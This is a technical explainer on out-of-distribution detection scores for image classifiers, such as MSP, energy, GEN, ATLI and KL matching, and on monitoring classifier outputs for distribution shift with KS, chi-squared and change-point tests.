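Two other kinds of classifier benefit more clearly from the maximum logit. The first kind can give an image several labels at once, such as "person" and "bicycle", so its probabilities need not add up to 1. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to such a network to compute the MSP, the AUROC fell by 19.6 percentage points. The second kind labels every pixel of a street scene. Where a car meets the road, the probability is split between two labels, so the MSP flags the outlines of ordinary objects. The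 maximum logit, however, can stay the same as the top label changes from one to the other. On simulated streets containing strange objects, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 27%, compared with 34% for the MSP.

### What separates the three scores

The MSP, the maximum logit and energy all use the top logit, and they differ in how they treat the rest. Let R be the sum of exp(zᵢ) over every label except the top one. Then

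- maximum logit = z₁
- energy = log(exp(z₁) + R)
- log MSP = z₁ − log(exp(z₁) + R)

Taking the logarithm of the MSP doesn't change how it ranks inputs. If the other logits stay the same, raising the top logit raises all three scores. If the top logit stays the same, raising the other logits increases the energy score, decreases the MSP and has no effect on the maximum logit. The choice between the scores therefore depends on whether one expects the other logits to be higher or lower for unfamiliar inputs.

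The energy score equals the maximum logit minus log MSP. When the network is very confident, log MSP is close to zero, so the energy score and the maximum logit are almost the same.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this derivation and tests the scores on networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. These are the FPR95 values for three of them, averaged over six OOD image sets.

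| Score | ResNet-50d | MobileNetV3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | **77.8%** | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| Maximum logit | 80.3% | 66.4% | **47.9%** |
| Energy | 86.1% | **64.3%** | 48.7% |

Each score has the lowest FPR95 on one network. Counting high runner-up logits against an input helps on ResNet-50d, while counting them in its favour helps on MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones. The result on Swin, a type of vision transformer, is much less decisive, because energy is only 0.7 points behind the best score. In Liu and colleagues' tests on four OOD sets, energy was slightly ahead of the maximum logit on a Swin network.

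The ranking of the scores also depends on the measure. The MSP had the highest AUROC of the three scores on five of the six networks that Shijo and colleagues tested, but the lowest FPR95 on only one. The MSP can be very low for an ordinary photograph of something with many similar labels, and a few such images lower the cut-off even if the MSP ranks most other pairs well.

Liu and colleagues tested GEN on six ImageNet networks. Averaging their results over the networks gives these figures.

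| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82% | 62% |
| Maximum logit | 82% | 58% |
| Energy | 80% | 61% |
| Entropy | 83% | 58% |
| GEN | 86% | 55% |

GEN did best overall using only probabilities, so a detector can do well without the size of the logits. However, its FPR95 was worse than the MSP's on the BiT network (81% against 79%), and both logit-based scores beat it on a vision transformer. The researchers showed how γ and M affected results on the same four OOD sets they used for the main comparison, which could favour GEN. They therefore also tested it on two more collections of scenes, where it beat the other scores that need no training data by about 1 percentage point in both AUROC and FPR95.

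These comparisons use networks with different architectures, but training alone can change which detector works best. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. No detector was best for all of them. Detection improved as classification accuracy rose, but declined when advanced training methods raised accuracy above the baseline. An operator who replaces a classifier with a more accurate one may therefore need a different score as well as a new cut-off.

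### Choosing which ranks to use

If the best treatment of the lower logits varies between networks, a detector could determine it for each network. Shijo and colleagues do this with ATLI (Adaptive Top-k Logits Integration). ATLI identifies logits by rank, so "the 190th logit" is the logit of whichever label ranked 190th for that image.

A logit's usefulness for detecting out-of-distribution inputs doesn't fall steadily with its rank. In Eva, a large vision transformer, the distributions of the 2nd and 350th logits overlapped heavily between ImageNet photographs and nature photographs from iNaturalist, but the 190th and 900th logits separated the two sets about as well as the top logit did. In ResNet-50d, the 350th logit was also useful.

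ATLI is set up once for each network:

1. Run the network on a sample of training images, sort the logits of each image, and record the mean and standard deviation at every rank.
2. Make artificial outliers. Half are blends of two training images from different classes, mixed equally. The other half are artificial penultimate features, drawn from the unlikely outer region of a Gaussian distribution fitted to the real ones and passed through the final layer.
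3. At each rank below the first, measure how well the logit separates training images from artificial outliers, by subtracting its FPR95 from its AUROC. Keep the best ranks, 100 of them in the main experiment.
4. Give each chosen rank a plus sign if its logit is higher on average for training images, or a minus sign if it is higher for the outliers.

To score a new input, ATLI sorts its logits and standardizes each one using the mean and standard deviation for its rank. It then adds the standardized top logit to the average of the signed values at the chosen ranks.

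For example, suppose ATLI selects only ranks 190 and 900 and gives both a minus sign. An input's top logit is 9. The training mean for the top logit is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so the standardized value is −1.5. The logits at the two lower ranks are 1.2 and 0.5 standard deviations above their training means. The score is −1.5 − (1.2 + 0.5) / 2, or −2.35. The low top logit and the high logits at the lower ranks both reduce the score, which suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

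ATLI's FPR95 averaged 47.8% over six networks, compared with 50.5% for GEN and 54.5% for the maximum logit. ATLI needs little data, since 1,000 training images gave almost the same result as 100,000.

The paper's results also show the method's limits. On MobileNetV3, plain energy had a lower FPR95 than ATLI (64.3% against 65.4%), and using ranks 10 to 80 instead of the adaptively chosen ones lowered ATLI's FPR95 to 60.8%. Adaptive selection had the lower FPR95 on five of the six networks, but the fixed range had the higher AUROC on three. However, the fixed range had an advantage because the researchers picked it after seeing which ranks worked on real OOD images.

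The results depend heavily on how the artificial outliers are made. On ResNet-50d, artificial features alone gave an FPR95 of 95%, which is no better than chance, while combining them with blended images gave 71%. The paper compares these recipes on the same six OOD sets as its main results, always with ImageNet as the training data. It doesn't show whether the same recipe would be best for other data, such as images of skin lesions.

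TRIM (Trimmed Rank with Inverse softMax probability) is an earlier method that uses probabilities from a fixed band of ranks just below the top few. *Investigation of out-of-distribution detection across various models and training methodologies* (2024) introduced it for networks trained with newer techniques, on which existing detectors often did poorly. Shijo and colleagues give the band as ranks 7 to 16 in one place and 6 to 15 in others, so anyone implementing TRIM will need to check the range in the original paper. The method presumably relies on familiar photographs leaving very little probability for labels this far down, which makes the inverse of those probabilities large.

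TRIM did badly in tests by Shijo and colleagues, although its earlier results were promising, according to the original paper. Its average FPR95 was 63.5%, against 58.3% for the MSP, and it beat the MSP only on ResNet-50d. Shijo and colleagues were comparing TRIM with their own method, a direct competitor, so a neutral comparison would be more convincing.

### ODIN and the effect of temperature

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, one of the first attempts to improve on the MSP without retraining the classifier. It makes two changes:

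1. Divide all the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. The score is the largest of the resulting probabilities.
2. For each pixel, work out whether raising or lowering its value would increase that score, change it by a small amount ε in that direction, and run the network again on the altered image.

The altered image is x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)), where S is the largest probability at temperature T and ∇ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. This change is meant to raise the score more for ID images than for OOD ones, widening the gap between their scores. *Igeood* treats temperature scaling alone as a separate version of ODIN for services that return only outputs, since computing the gradient requires the network's parameters.

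ODIN's headline result was a drop in the false-acceptance rate from 34.7% to 4.3% with 95% of ID images accepted. Later results have been much weaker. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an FPR95 of 64% for ODIN in its CIFAR-10 comparison, against 37% for the plain MSP. On the six ImageNet networks of Liu and colleagues, ODIN averaged 57%, close to the maximum logit's 58%. One likely reason is that ODIN, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, assumes its settings can be tuned for each source of OOD images, and an operator usually doesn't have examples of the inputs that will cause trouble.

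The temperature has an effect that is easy to work out. When T is very large, the top probability is approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (z₁ − z̄) / T)

where z̄ is the average of all the logits. The ranking then depends only on how far the top logit is above that average. This explains the earlier example in which input B overtook input A at temperature 3. The top logit is 3.6 above the average for B and only 2.4 above it for A.

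*Revisiting Logit Distributions* uses nearly this quantity as its score, LogitGap, which is the top logit minus the average of the logits ranked 2 to N. With N = 2, it is the margin between the top two logits. With N = K, it ranks inputs as the MSP does at a very high temperature. The paper states that LogitGap's advantage over the MSP grows with the temperature, but the formula above implies that the two rankings converge.

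An N between these extremes is more useful because it leaves out the least likely labels. In the paper's tests with 100 ImageNet classes, results were best and fairly stable when N was between 20% and 50% of the number of labels. But LogitGap always treats high runner-up logits as evidence that an input is out-of-distribution, so it would probably do poorly on a network like MobileNetV3, where Shijo and colleagues found that the opposite sign works better.

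### Comparing the output with stored class templates

All the scores so far ignore which label each number belongs to. KL matching, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced alongside the maximum logit, uses this information. Like OpenMax, it stores a typical output for each class, but as probabilities rather than logits.

To prepare it, the developer runs the classifier on held-out ID images and groups them by predicted label. The average probability vector of each group becomes that class's template. This step doesn't require the true labels. For a new input with probabilities p, the score is

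−minₖ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / dₖᵢ)

where dₖᵢ is the probability of label i in the template for class k. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

For example, suppose the template for "omelette" in the food classifier is omelette 0.60, pancake 0.30, pizza 0.06, soup 0.02 and salad 0.02. A photograph with these probabilities has a divergence of zero. If another photograph has the values for pancake and soup swapped, its MSP, margin, entropy and GEN score are the same, because its sorted probabilities are the same. But its divergence from the template is 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.02) + 0.02 × log(0.02 / 0.30), or about 0.76. Unless another template is closer, KL matching scores it as much less familiar, because the classifier doesn't usually give soup a high probability when it predicts omelette.

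The templates also handle similar classes. The classifier usually spreads its output for a husky over several breeds, so a confidence of 0.40 matches the husky template and isn't treated as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that KL matching and the maximum logit performed similarly, both averaging an FPR95 of 36% on ImageNet. They preferred the maximum logit because it needs no extra data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the usefulness of the templates varied a lot between networks. KL matching had a lower FPR95 than GEN on BiT (56% versus 81%) but a higher one on Swin (47% versus 32%).

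Storage and computation grow with the square of the number of labels, K, because the method compares every input with K templates of K numbers each. The templates contain a million numbers in total for ImageNet and 400 million for a classifier with 20,000 labels. Yang and colleagues consider this prohibitive for tens of thousands of labels.

*Igeood* measures the distance between two probability vectors p and q as 2 arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)). It sums the distances from an input's vector to all the stored class centres because this worked slightly better than taking the smallest distance. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses the label ranking that usually accompanies each predicted class, but it requires training the network with a special ranking loss.

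### When a service returns only the top few probabilities

Many operators use a classifier that runs on someone else's servers and returns only the k most probable labels. They can still compute some of the scores exactly, but they can only narrow others to a range, and they can't compute the rest at all.

In the earlier sled dog example, a classifier with 1,000 labels gave its top five labels probabilities of 0.34, 0.28, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05. The MSP is 0.34 and the margin is 0.06. The entropy also depends on how the remaining 0.10 is divided among the other 995 labels.

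1. The five known labels contribute 1.36 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).
2. Entropy is lowest when the remainder is as concentrated as possible. No hidden label can exceed 0.05, because it would then have made the list, so the extreme case is two labels at 0.05 each. They add 2 × 0.05 × log(1 / 0.05), or 0.30.
3. Entropy is highest when the remainder is spread evenly, with 0.10 / 995 for each label. This adds 0.10 × log(9,950), or 0.92.

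The true entropy is therefore between 1.66 and 2.28 nats. A detector that flags inputs with an entropy above 2.5 nats can accept this one, and a detector with a threshold of 1.5 can flag it. With a threshold of 2.0, the five probabilities aren't enough to decide.

The missing values affect GEN much more. With M = 100 and γ = 0.1, the same reasoning only bounds the sum in its formula between 5.5 and 51.9, because small probabilities contribute so much to it. An operator could compute GEN over the top five alone, but that is a different score from the one Liu and colleagues tested.

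Top-k probabilities place no bounds on the maximum logit or energy, since even all 1,000 probabilities don't determine the overall level of the logits. An operator can still recover the differences between the top k logits, because zᵢ − zⱼ = log pᵢ − log pⱼ, and can therefore compute LogitGap exactly for any N up to k. In the example, the gap between the top two logits is log(0.34 / 0.28), or 0.19, and LogitGap with N = 5 is 1.09.

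A short list still leaves out potentially useful labels. Five labels are only 0.5% of a 1,000-label set, while GEN worked best with about 10% of the labels and LogitGap with 20% to 50%. Some of ATLI's useful ranks in Eva were also far too low for any short list to include. If the service lets the operator choose k, a larger value is worth requesting even if nobody will read the extra labels.

An operator can use a short list consistently by combining all the hidden labels into a single "other" label. In the example, "other" has a probability of 0.10, and the entropy over the six labels is 1.59 nats. This grouped entropy is lower than the full entropy unless only one hidden label has any probability, in which case the two are equal. If the operator groups the template's labels in the same way, the grouped divergence is a lower limit for the full divergence in KL matching. The underestimate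 itself does no harm if the operator sets the cut-off with ID outputs shortened to the same k.

The same arithmetic applies to classifiers built on language models and vision-language models. CLIP, for example, classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each label. *Revisiting Logit Distributions* tested CLIP with ImageNet's 1,000 labels against three sets of new classes.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
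|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75% | 82% |
| Maximum logit | 77% | 77% |
| MSP | 77% | 79% |
| LogitGap | 79% | 75% |

LogitGap's lead is small, and all four scores would miss about three-quarters or more of the new classes at this threshold. These tests also used a large share of CLIP's logits, so they don't show how well LogitGap would work with only a top-5 list.

A developer can also turn a language model into a classifier by asking it to answer with one label. If the service returns log-probabilities, they usually cover only the most likely tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The missing probability includes answers that aren't labels, such as "I" at the start of "I am not sure". A large missing share might be a useful warning, but it could also mean the model would phrase a correct answer differently. The LogitGap paper leaves text and speech to future work, so its results on images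 may not carry over.

### What each score needs

The table lists what a detector needs to compute each score for one input and what data it needs beforehand. Every score also requires held-out ID inputs to set the cut-off.

| Score | Needed for each input | Reference data needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Top probability | None |
| Margin | Top 2 probabilities | None |
| LogitGap | Top N probabilities or logits | None, or up to 100 ID examples to choose N |
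| TRIM | Roughly the top 16 probabilities | None |
| GEN | Top M probabilities (100 for ImageNet) | None |
| Entropy | All probabilities | None |
| KL matching | All probabilities | Held-out ID inputs, without labels |
| ODIN, temperature only | All probabilities or logits | OOD examples, if used to tune the temperature |
| ODIN, with altered input | Logits and gradients | OOD examples, if used to tune both settings |
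| Maximum logit | Top logit | None |
| Energy | All logits | None |
| ATLI | All logits | Training images, plus access to the final layer to make artificial outliers |

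## Monitoring confidence and label distributions across many inputs

Instead of judging each score as it arrives, an operator can collect scores from thousands of inputs and check whether their distribution has changed.

### Setting up the comparison

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on held-out in-distribution (ID) inputs and store the confidence and predicted label of each. These records are the reference.
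2. Choose a window, which is the number of inputs or the length of time to cover in each comparison.
3. Compare the confidences and labels in each window with the reference.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, find the inputs responsible and examine them and their top-k lists.

The reference should match the conditions in which the system will run. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019) recommends recording it at the installation site while an expert is still there to confirm that conditions are normal. Unchecked live inputs make a poor reference because they may already include unfamiliar ones. Retraining the classifier changes its confidences, so it requires a new reference.

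Long windows reveal smaller changes but delay the alarm, so it can make sense to run both hourly and weekly comparisons. Many streams follow a daily cycle. If people photograph pancakes in the morning and soup at night, an hourly window should be compared with the same hour on earlier days.

An average is too little to log. These summaries take up little space and respond to different changes:

| Summary of each window | A change it can reveal |
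|---|---|
| Percentiles of confidence, such as the 1st, 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th | A small group of very low values, or too many very high ones |
| Percentiles of entropy | Probability spread over more labels while the top confidence stays the same |
| Percentiles of the margin | More near-ties between two labels |
| Count of each predicted label | A new class that always gets the same known label |
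| Count of each pair of first and second labels | A new class with an unusual runner-up |

Suppose the top two predictions are "pancake" followed by "pizza" for 0.5% of the reference photographs but 4% of this week's. A newly popular flatbread could cause this without changing average confidence. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 999,000 possible ordered pairs, so only the common ones are practical to log.

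Two invented streams, each reduced to ten typical confidences, show what the average can hide.

| Stream | Confidences, from lowest to highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60, 0.70, 0.76, 0.82, 0.86, 0.89, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.84 |
| This week | 0.36, 0.40, 0.80, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.84 |

The median has risen from 0.875 to 0.975 and the two lowest values have fallen to 0.40 or below, but a chart of average confidence would show neither change. Perhaps a better phone camera has made most photographs easier to classify, while one photograph in five now shows something unfamiliar.

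### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares whole distributions. For any confidence x, let F(x) be the share of reference inputs with a confidence of x or less, and let G(x) be the same share for the window. The KS distance is the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

In the example, nine of the ten reference values are 0.95 or less, compared with three of this week's. The gap at 0.95 is therefore 0.6, and no other point has a larger one.

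Some gap will appear by chance even if nothing has changed. If the reference is much larger than the window, the distance that chance exceeds with probability α is approximately

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

where n is the number of inputs in the window. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, this critical distance is about 1.63/√n, or 0.16 for 100 inputs, 0.05 for 1,000 and 0.016 for 10,000. The approximation is slightly too high for very small windows. The exact value for ten inputs is 0.49, so if thousands of reference photographs had the shape shown above, ten new ones with this week's values would be enough for an alarm.

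The critical distance doesn't depend on the shape of the reference distribution, so the same formula works for every classifier and score. Sun and Lampert add that calibrating the classifier doesn't affect the test, which is true of any adjustment that keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence. Temperature scaling can change that order when there are more than two labels, so an operator who changes the temperature should record a new reference distribution.

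### How the test performed on image classifiers

Sun and Lampert call their version of the test KS(conf). They ran it on five ImageNet classifiers of the time, with 50,000 held-out images as the reference. To test semantic shift, they used photographs of ten animal classes that the networks had no label for. They also simulated a frozen camera by filling a window with copies of one image.

They first showed why single inputs were not enough. For the animal photographs, the confidence distributions of ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) images overlapped so much that the total variation distance between them was below 0.2 for every network. The share of OOD inputs flagged by any test on single confidences can therefore exceed the share of ID inputs it flags by no more than 0.2, and a cut-off on confidence can't have an AUROC above 68%.

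With windows of 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the results were much better. The table shows detection rates, averaged over the five networks, for KS(conf) and two tests on average confidence. One of these two tests raises an alarm only if the average is too low, and the other if it is too low or too high.

| Images in the window | KS(conf) | Average too low | Average too low or too high |
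|---|---|---|---|
| All ten animals | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Bobcats | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sheep | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Blue whales | 100% | 0% | 43% |
| Copies of one ImageNet image | 100% | 40% | 96% |

The networks were more confident about bobcats than about ImageNet's classes, so a test for falling confidence could not detect them. The KS test easily detects frozen images because identical confidences make G jump from 0 to 1 at a single point. Wherever that point is, the gap to F is at least 0.5 on one side of the jump, and the critical distance for 30 inputs is 0.29. No test on single inputs could detect this fault, since each copy is an ordinary ID image.

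Camera faults were harder to detect. For each fault, Sun and Lampert looked for the smallest window, from a list of sizes up to 10,000, that detected it in all 10,000 trials.

| Fault | SqueezeNet | ResNet-50 | NASNet-A Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image upside down | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Slight blur | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Red and blue swapped | 500 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Brightness halved | 500 | 3,000 | Not caught |
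| Moderate sensor noise | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Faint sensor noise | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

NASNet-A Large was the most accurate of the five networks and needed the largest windows. The researchers didn't measure accuracy on the damaged images, but it may have needed larger windows because the faults barely affected its labels. However, in an extreme case where they replaced every pixel with random black or white, the network labelled all the images "window screen" with high confidence, which suggests that the faults did affect its labels.

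All five networks date from before 2019, and they differed so much from one another that an operator can't reuse their window sizes for a current classifier. But the operator can easily repeat the test by damaging held-out images and recording how many the monitor needs to detect the change.

### How few unfamiliar inputs a window can reveal

In most of these experiments the whole window had changed. In practice, new dishes might make up a few percent of the photographs, and the familiar ones dilute their effect. If a share q of the window is OOD, with distribution H, and the rest follows the reference, the window's expected distribution is

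G(x) = (1 − q) F(x) + q H(x)

Subtracting F(x) leaves q × (H(x) − F(x)). H(x) and F(x) are shares, so they differ by at most 1, and this expected distance is at most q, however strange the OOD inputs are. It reaches q only if the OOD confidences are all lower or all higher than every ID confidence.

The expected KS distance reaches the critical value at the 1% level when q is at least 1.63/√n, so the test needs at least (1.63/q)² inputs. That is about 265 inputs if 10% of them are OOD and about 26,500 if 1% are. These figures assume that the KS distance between the OOD and ID confidences is 1. If it is d, the test needs at least (1.63/(qd))² inputs.

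| OOD share of the window | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 265 | 1,060 | 6,600 |
| 1% | 26,500 | 106,000 | 660,000 |

At these sample sizes, the expected gap only equals the critical distance, so whether the alarm goes off still depends on chance, and reliable detection takes more inputs.

The limit applies to the KS test, and another test on the same window can do better. Suppose 1% of ID inputs fall below some low confidence threshold. A window of 1,000 ID inputs then contains about ten such values, and 19 or more less than 1% of the time. If ten OOD inputs below that threshold join the window, the expected count doubles to about 20. Counting low values can therefore reveal 1% contamination with about 1,000 inputs, because few ID inputs have such low confidence.

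DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a monitoring library, accordingly describes the KS test as most sensitive to changes in the bulk of a distribution and recommends the Anderson–Darling test for rare, extreme values. That test also sums the gaps between the two distributions, but gives more weight to those in the tails.

The advantage shrinks when OOD inputs have confidences similar to those of ID inputs. On ImageNet-OOD, a cut-off that flagged 5% of ID images flagged only about 23% of images from new classes. In a window of 1,000 images, the expected number of flags rises noticeably, from 50 to 68, if 10% are from new classes, but if only 1% are, it rises to 52, which is too small a change to notice.

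Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, measured the smallest detectable share of inputs from an unseen class. They trained classifiers with one class left out, mixed a growing share of that class into the test data, and used standard two-sample tests to compare confidences with the reference. They counted a share as detectable if at least half of the simulated windows triggered an alarm.

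| Data | Classifier | Smallest detectable share, depending on the class left out |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Neural network | 1% to 2% |
| MNIST digits | Logistic regression | 2% to 7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Neural network | 6% to 14%, but cars never |
| Loan applications | Random forest | 1% to 3% |

The neural network for digits was 99% accurate and the logistic regression was 92% accurate. An accurate classifier is confident about almost every familiar digit, so a few uncertain predictions stand out. The percentages also depend on the size of the window, so they show which classifiers are easier to monitor but don't give an operator a usable limit.

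### Counting predicted labels

The distribution of predicted labels can change even when the distribution of confidences doesn't. The usual way to compare label counts is the chi-squared test, which squares the difference between each label's observed and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results.

Lipton, Wang and Smola gave this idea some theoretical support in 2018, when they proposed black box shift detection as a way to detect label shift, a change in class frequencies alone. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of soups and salads, and labels 90% of the soups and 20% of the salads as soup. If soups make up a share s of the photographs, the share labelled soup is 0.2 + 0.7s, so any change in s changes the share labelled soup. The argument fails only if different mixtures of classes produce the same distribution of predicted labels, as when the classifier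 labels soups and salads as soup equally often.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, in *Failing Loudly* (2019), tested the idea on other kinds of shift. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets by adding noise, rotating images, removing a class and making adversarial changes. One monitor applied a chi-squared test to the predicted labels. Another applied a separate KS test to each of the ten softmax probabilities. Ten tests at the 5% level would give too many false alarms, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. The second monitor therefore reported a shift only if at least one test was significant at 0.5%.

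| Detection rate with a window of | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels, all shifts | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Softmax probabilities, all shifts | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Softmax probabilities, 10% of inputs changed | 15% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Softmax probabilities, all inputs changed | 41% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Softmax probabilities gave the best results of all the representations tested, including raw pixels and the features of autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress images. Even 10,000 inputs were not always enough to detect a shift, partly because some shifts were so faint that missing them would do no harm. Using only the labels clearly reduced detection, so label counts are better used alongside confidences than instead of them.

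Chi-squared tests also need enough inputs for each label. A common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five per label, which means 5,000 inputs for 1,000 equally common classes. Sun and Lampert used windows of at most 1,000 inputs with 1,000 classes, and the test raised far too many false alarms. An operator whose windows are too small can merge rare labels into broader groups, or draw many random windows from the reference data and set the threshold at the value that the test statistic exceeds in only 1% of them.

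Ackerman and colleagues rejected label counts altogether because four outlier-detection methods flagged some classes even in unchanged data. Those methods looked for unusually common or rare labels within a single window. A flagged label, such as the digit 1, may be common in the reference data too, so their result isn't evidence against comparing each label with its own past frequency.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

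A change in confidence is hard to translate into a number that matters to users unless the classifier is well calibrated, in which case its average confidence estimates its accuracy. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, January 2025) proves that this estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the window of inputs grows, provided that the classifier remains calibrated on the new inputs.

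They also derive a range for the window's accuracy. If each prediction with confidence s is right with probability s, independently of the others, its variance is Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) / n². For 500 photographs with the confidences of the reference stream above, the estimated accuracy is 84%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 87%.

The paper tests the method on synthetic data with two features and two classes, in windows of 500. Covariate shift made hard examples more common. The table shows the data with a circular boundary, after calibration on held-out examples.

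| Classifier | Accuracy, before and after the strongest shift | Average error of the estimate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 92%, 87% | 0.9, 1.1 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 91%, 86% | 0.9, 1.4 points |
| Logistic regression | 80%, 52% | 1.4, 26.8 points |

For LightGBM, the estimate could reveal a five-point drop in accuracy. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, had a calibration error of 0.1% before the shift. Afterwards it was right about half the time, and its average confidence was still far too high. The estimate was therefore worst in the case where an operator would most need a warning, and good calibration on in-distribution data doesn't guarantee a good estimate under shift.

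Two of the paper's four authors work for NannyML, which has an interest in the method because its monitoring software uses this kind of estimate. The paper nevertheless criticises NannyML's own confidence bands as far too wide, and warns against relying on the estimate when the relation between inputs and labels may change or when the classifier receives inputs from regions absent from its training data.

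OOD inputs from new classes are such a case. If 10% of the food classifier's photographs are selfies, and it labels them with a confidence of 0.826, average confidence stays at about 0.84. Every label on a selfie is wrong, so true accuracy is at most about 76%. Average confidence estimates accuracy only on inputs that belong to the classifier's classes, so an operator needs other evidence that nearly all inputs belong to those classes.

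### Harmless changes in class frequencies

Seasonal label shift, such as more soup and less salad in winter, can set off an alarm. Suppose the operator expects 200 soups and 200 salads in 1,000 photographs, based on the food classifier's reference, and a winter window has 260 soups and 140 salads with no other changes. The chi-squared statistic is 60²/200 + 60²/200 = 36, far above the critical value of 13.3 for five labels at the 1% level. If confidence averages 0.90 for soup and 0.75 for salad, the overall average also rises by 0.009, which would trigger an alarm in a large window.

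Ackerman and colleagues say that a change like this would not normally affect accuracy, while DataEval warns that a classifier trained on the old frequencies will predict the formerly common classes too often. The size of the effect depends on the classifier. If it labels 95% of soups and 80% of salads correctly, overall accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points in winter. The effect is larger if a class that was rare in training becomes common and resembles another class, because the classifier learned to favour the other class in doubtful cases.

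An operator can check whether anything besides the label frequencies has changed by comparing confidences separately for each predicted label, such as this week's soups with the reference soups. Another option is to reweight the reference data to match this week's label frequencies before running the KS test. Both checks are approximate, because a change in the frequencies of the true classes also changes the fraction of photographs labelled soup that really show soup.

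The drawback of separate comparisons is that each has fewer inputs. In most of the experiments by Ackerman and colleagues, a single test on all confidences did at least as well as the best single-label test, and it sometimes raised an alarm when no single-label test did. It therefore makes sense to use the overall test to raise alarms and the single-label tests to explain them.

### Changes that leave no trace

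The cars in the CIFAR-10 experiment show the opposite problem. The network trained without cars gave them confidences so similar to those of its known classes that no proportion of cars in the inputs triggered an alarm. Confident mistakes are hard to detect on single inputs, and collecting more of them doesn't help if their confidence distribution is the same as that of the known classes. DataEval notes that entropy tests also miss such inputs, although they have the advantage of ignoring lighting changes that don't make the classifier less certain.

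Label counts might still reveal the cars. Suppose the nine known classes are equally common, cars make up 100 of 1,000 images, and the network labels every car as a truck. Trucks would then account for 200 predictions instead of the expected 111 or so, giving a chi-squared statistic of about 80 against a critical value of 20. An operator would see the surge in trucks and find the cars by looking at the images. If the network spread the cars over all nine labels in the usual proportions, the counts would not reveal them either.

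A small random audit covers both cases. If a person checks 50 random inputs and 10% of the stream is OOD, the chance of seeing at least one OOD input is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If 1% of the stream is OOD, the chance is only 39%, but it rises to 92% after five such audits. The audit doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, so it works as well on confident mistakes as on uncertain ones. Monitoring the network's internal features or the inputs themselves can catch some of these changes without manual checking.

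### Repeated tests and false alarms

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, a monitor that runs every hour (8,760 tests a year) will produce about 88 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Sun and Lampert cite studies showing that operators who get too many false alarms ignore them or switch the system off.

False alarms accumulate more slowly with overlapping windows than with separate ones, but they still accumulate. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) simulated 100 random values with no drift and tested the average after 20 values, after 21, and so on, at the 5% level. At least one of the 81 tests raised a false alarm in 23% of the simulations. With 81 separate windows, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98.4%.

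The easiest remedy is a stricter significance level. If hourly tests are to average one false alarm a year, the level must be 1/8,760, which raises the critical distance from 1.63/√n to 2.21/√n. The window then needs to be only about 1.8 times as large to detect the same change. For 10% contamination in the best case, that means 490 inputs instead of 265. If the monitor also tests entropy, margins and label counts, the operator should divide the level among all the tests.

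After each new input, change-point methods split the history at every possible point, so they need no fixed window. They compare the values before and after each split and keep the largest difference. They raise an alarm if this difference exceeds a threshold, which changes over time to keep the chance of a false alarm at each input constant, given that none has occurred yet. If that chance is 1 in 50,000, a false alarm occurs once every 50,000 inputs on average. These methods also estimate when the change began, which makes the cause easier to trace.

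Ackerman and colleagues tried this in 2021 on 300 simulated streams. After 1,000 ordinary digits, photographs of objects began to appear, at first in one of every 20 inputs. In 58% of the streams, repeated t-tests against the first 20 digits raised a false alarm before any photograph appeared. A change-point method based on the Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test, raised false alarms in only 0.3% of streams and still detected most changes soon after they began. A version based on the t-test had a false-alarm rate of 16% and detected changes more slowly, so the choice of test matters as well as the correction.

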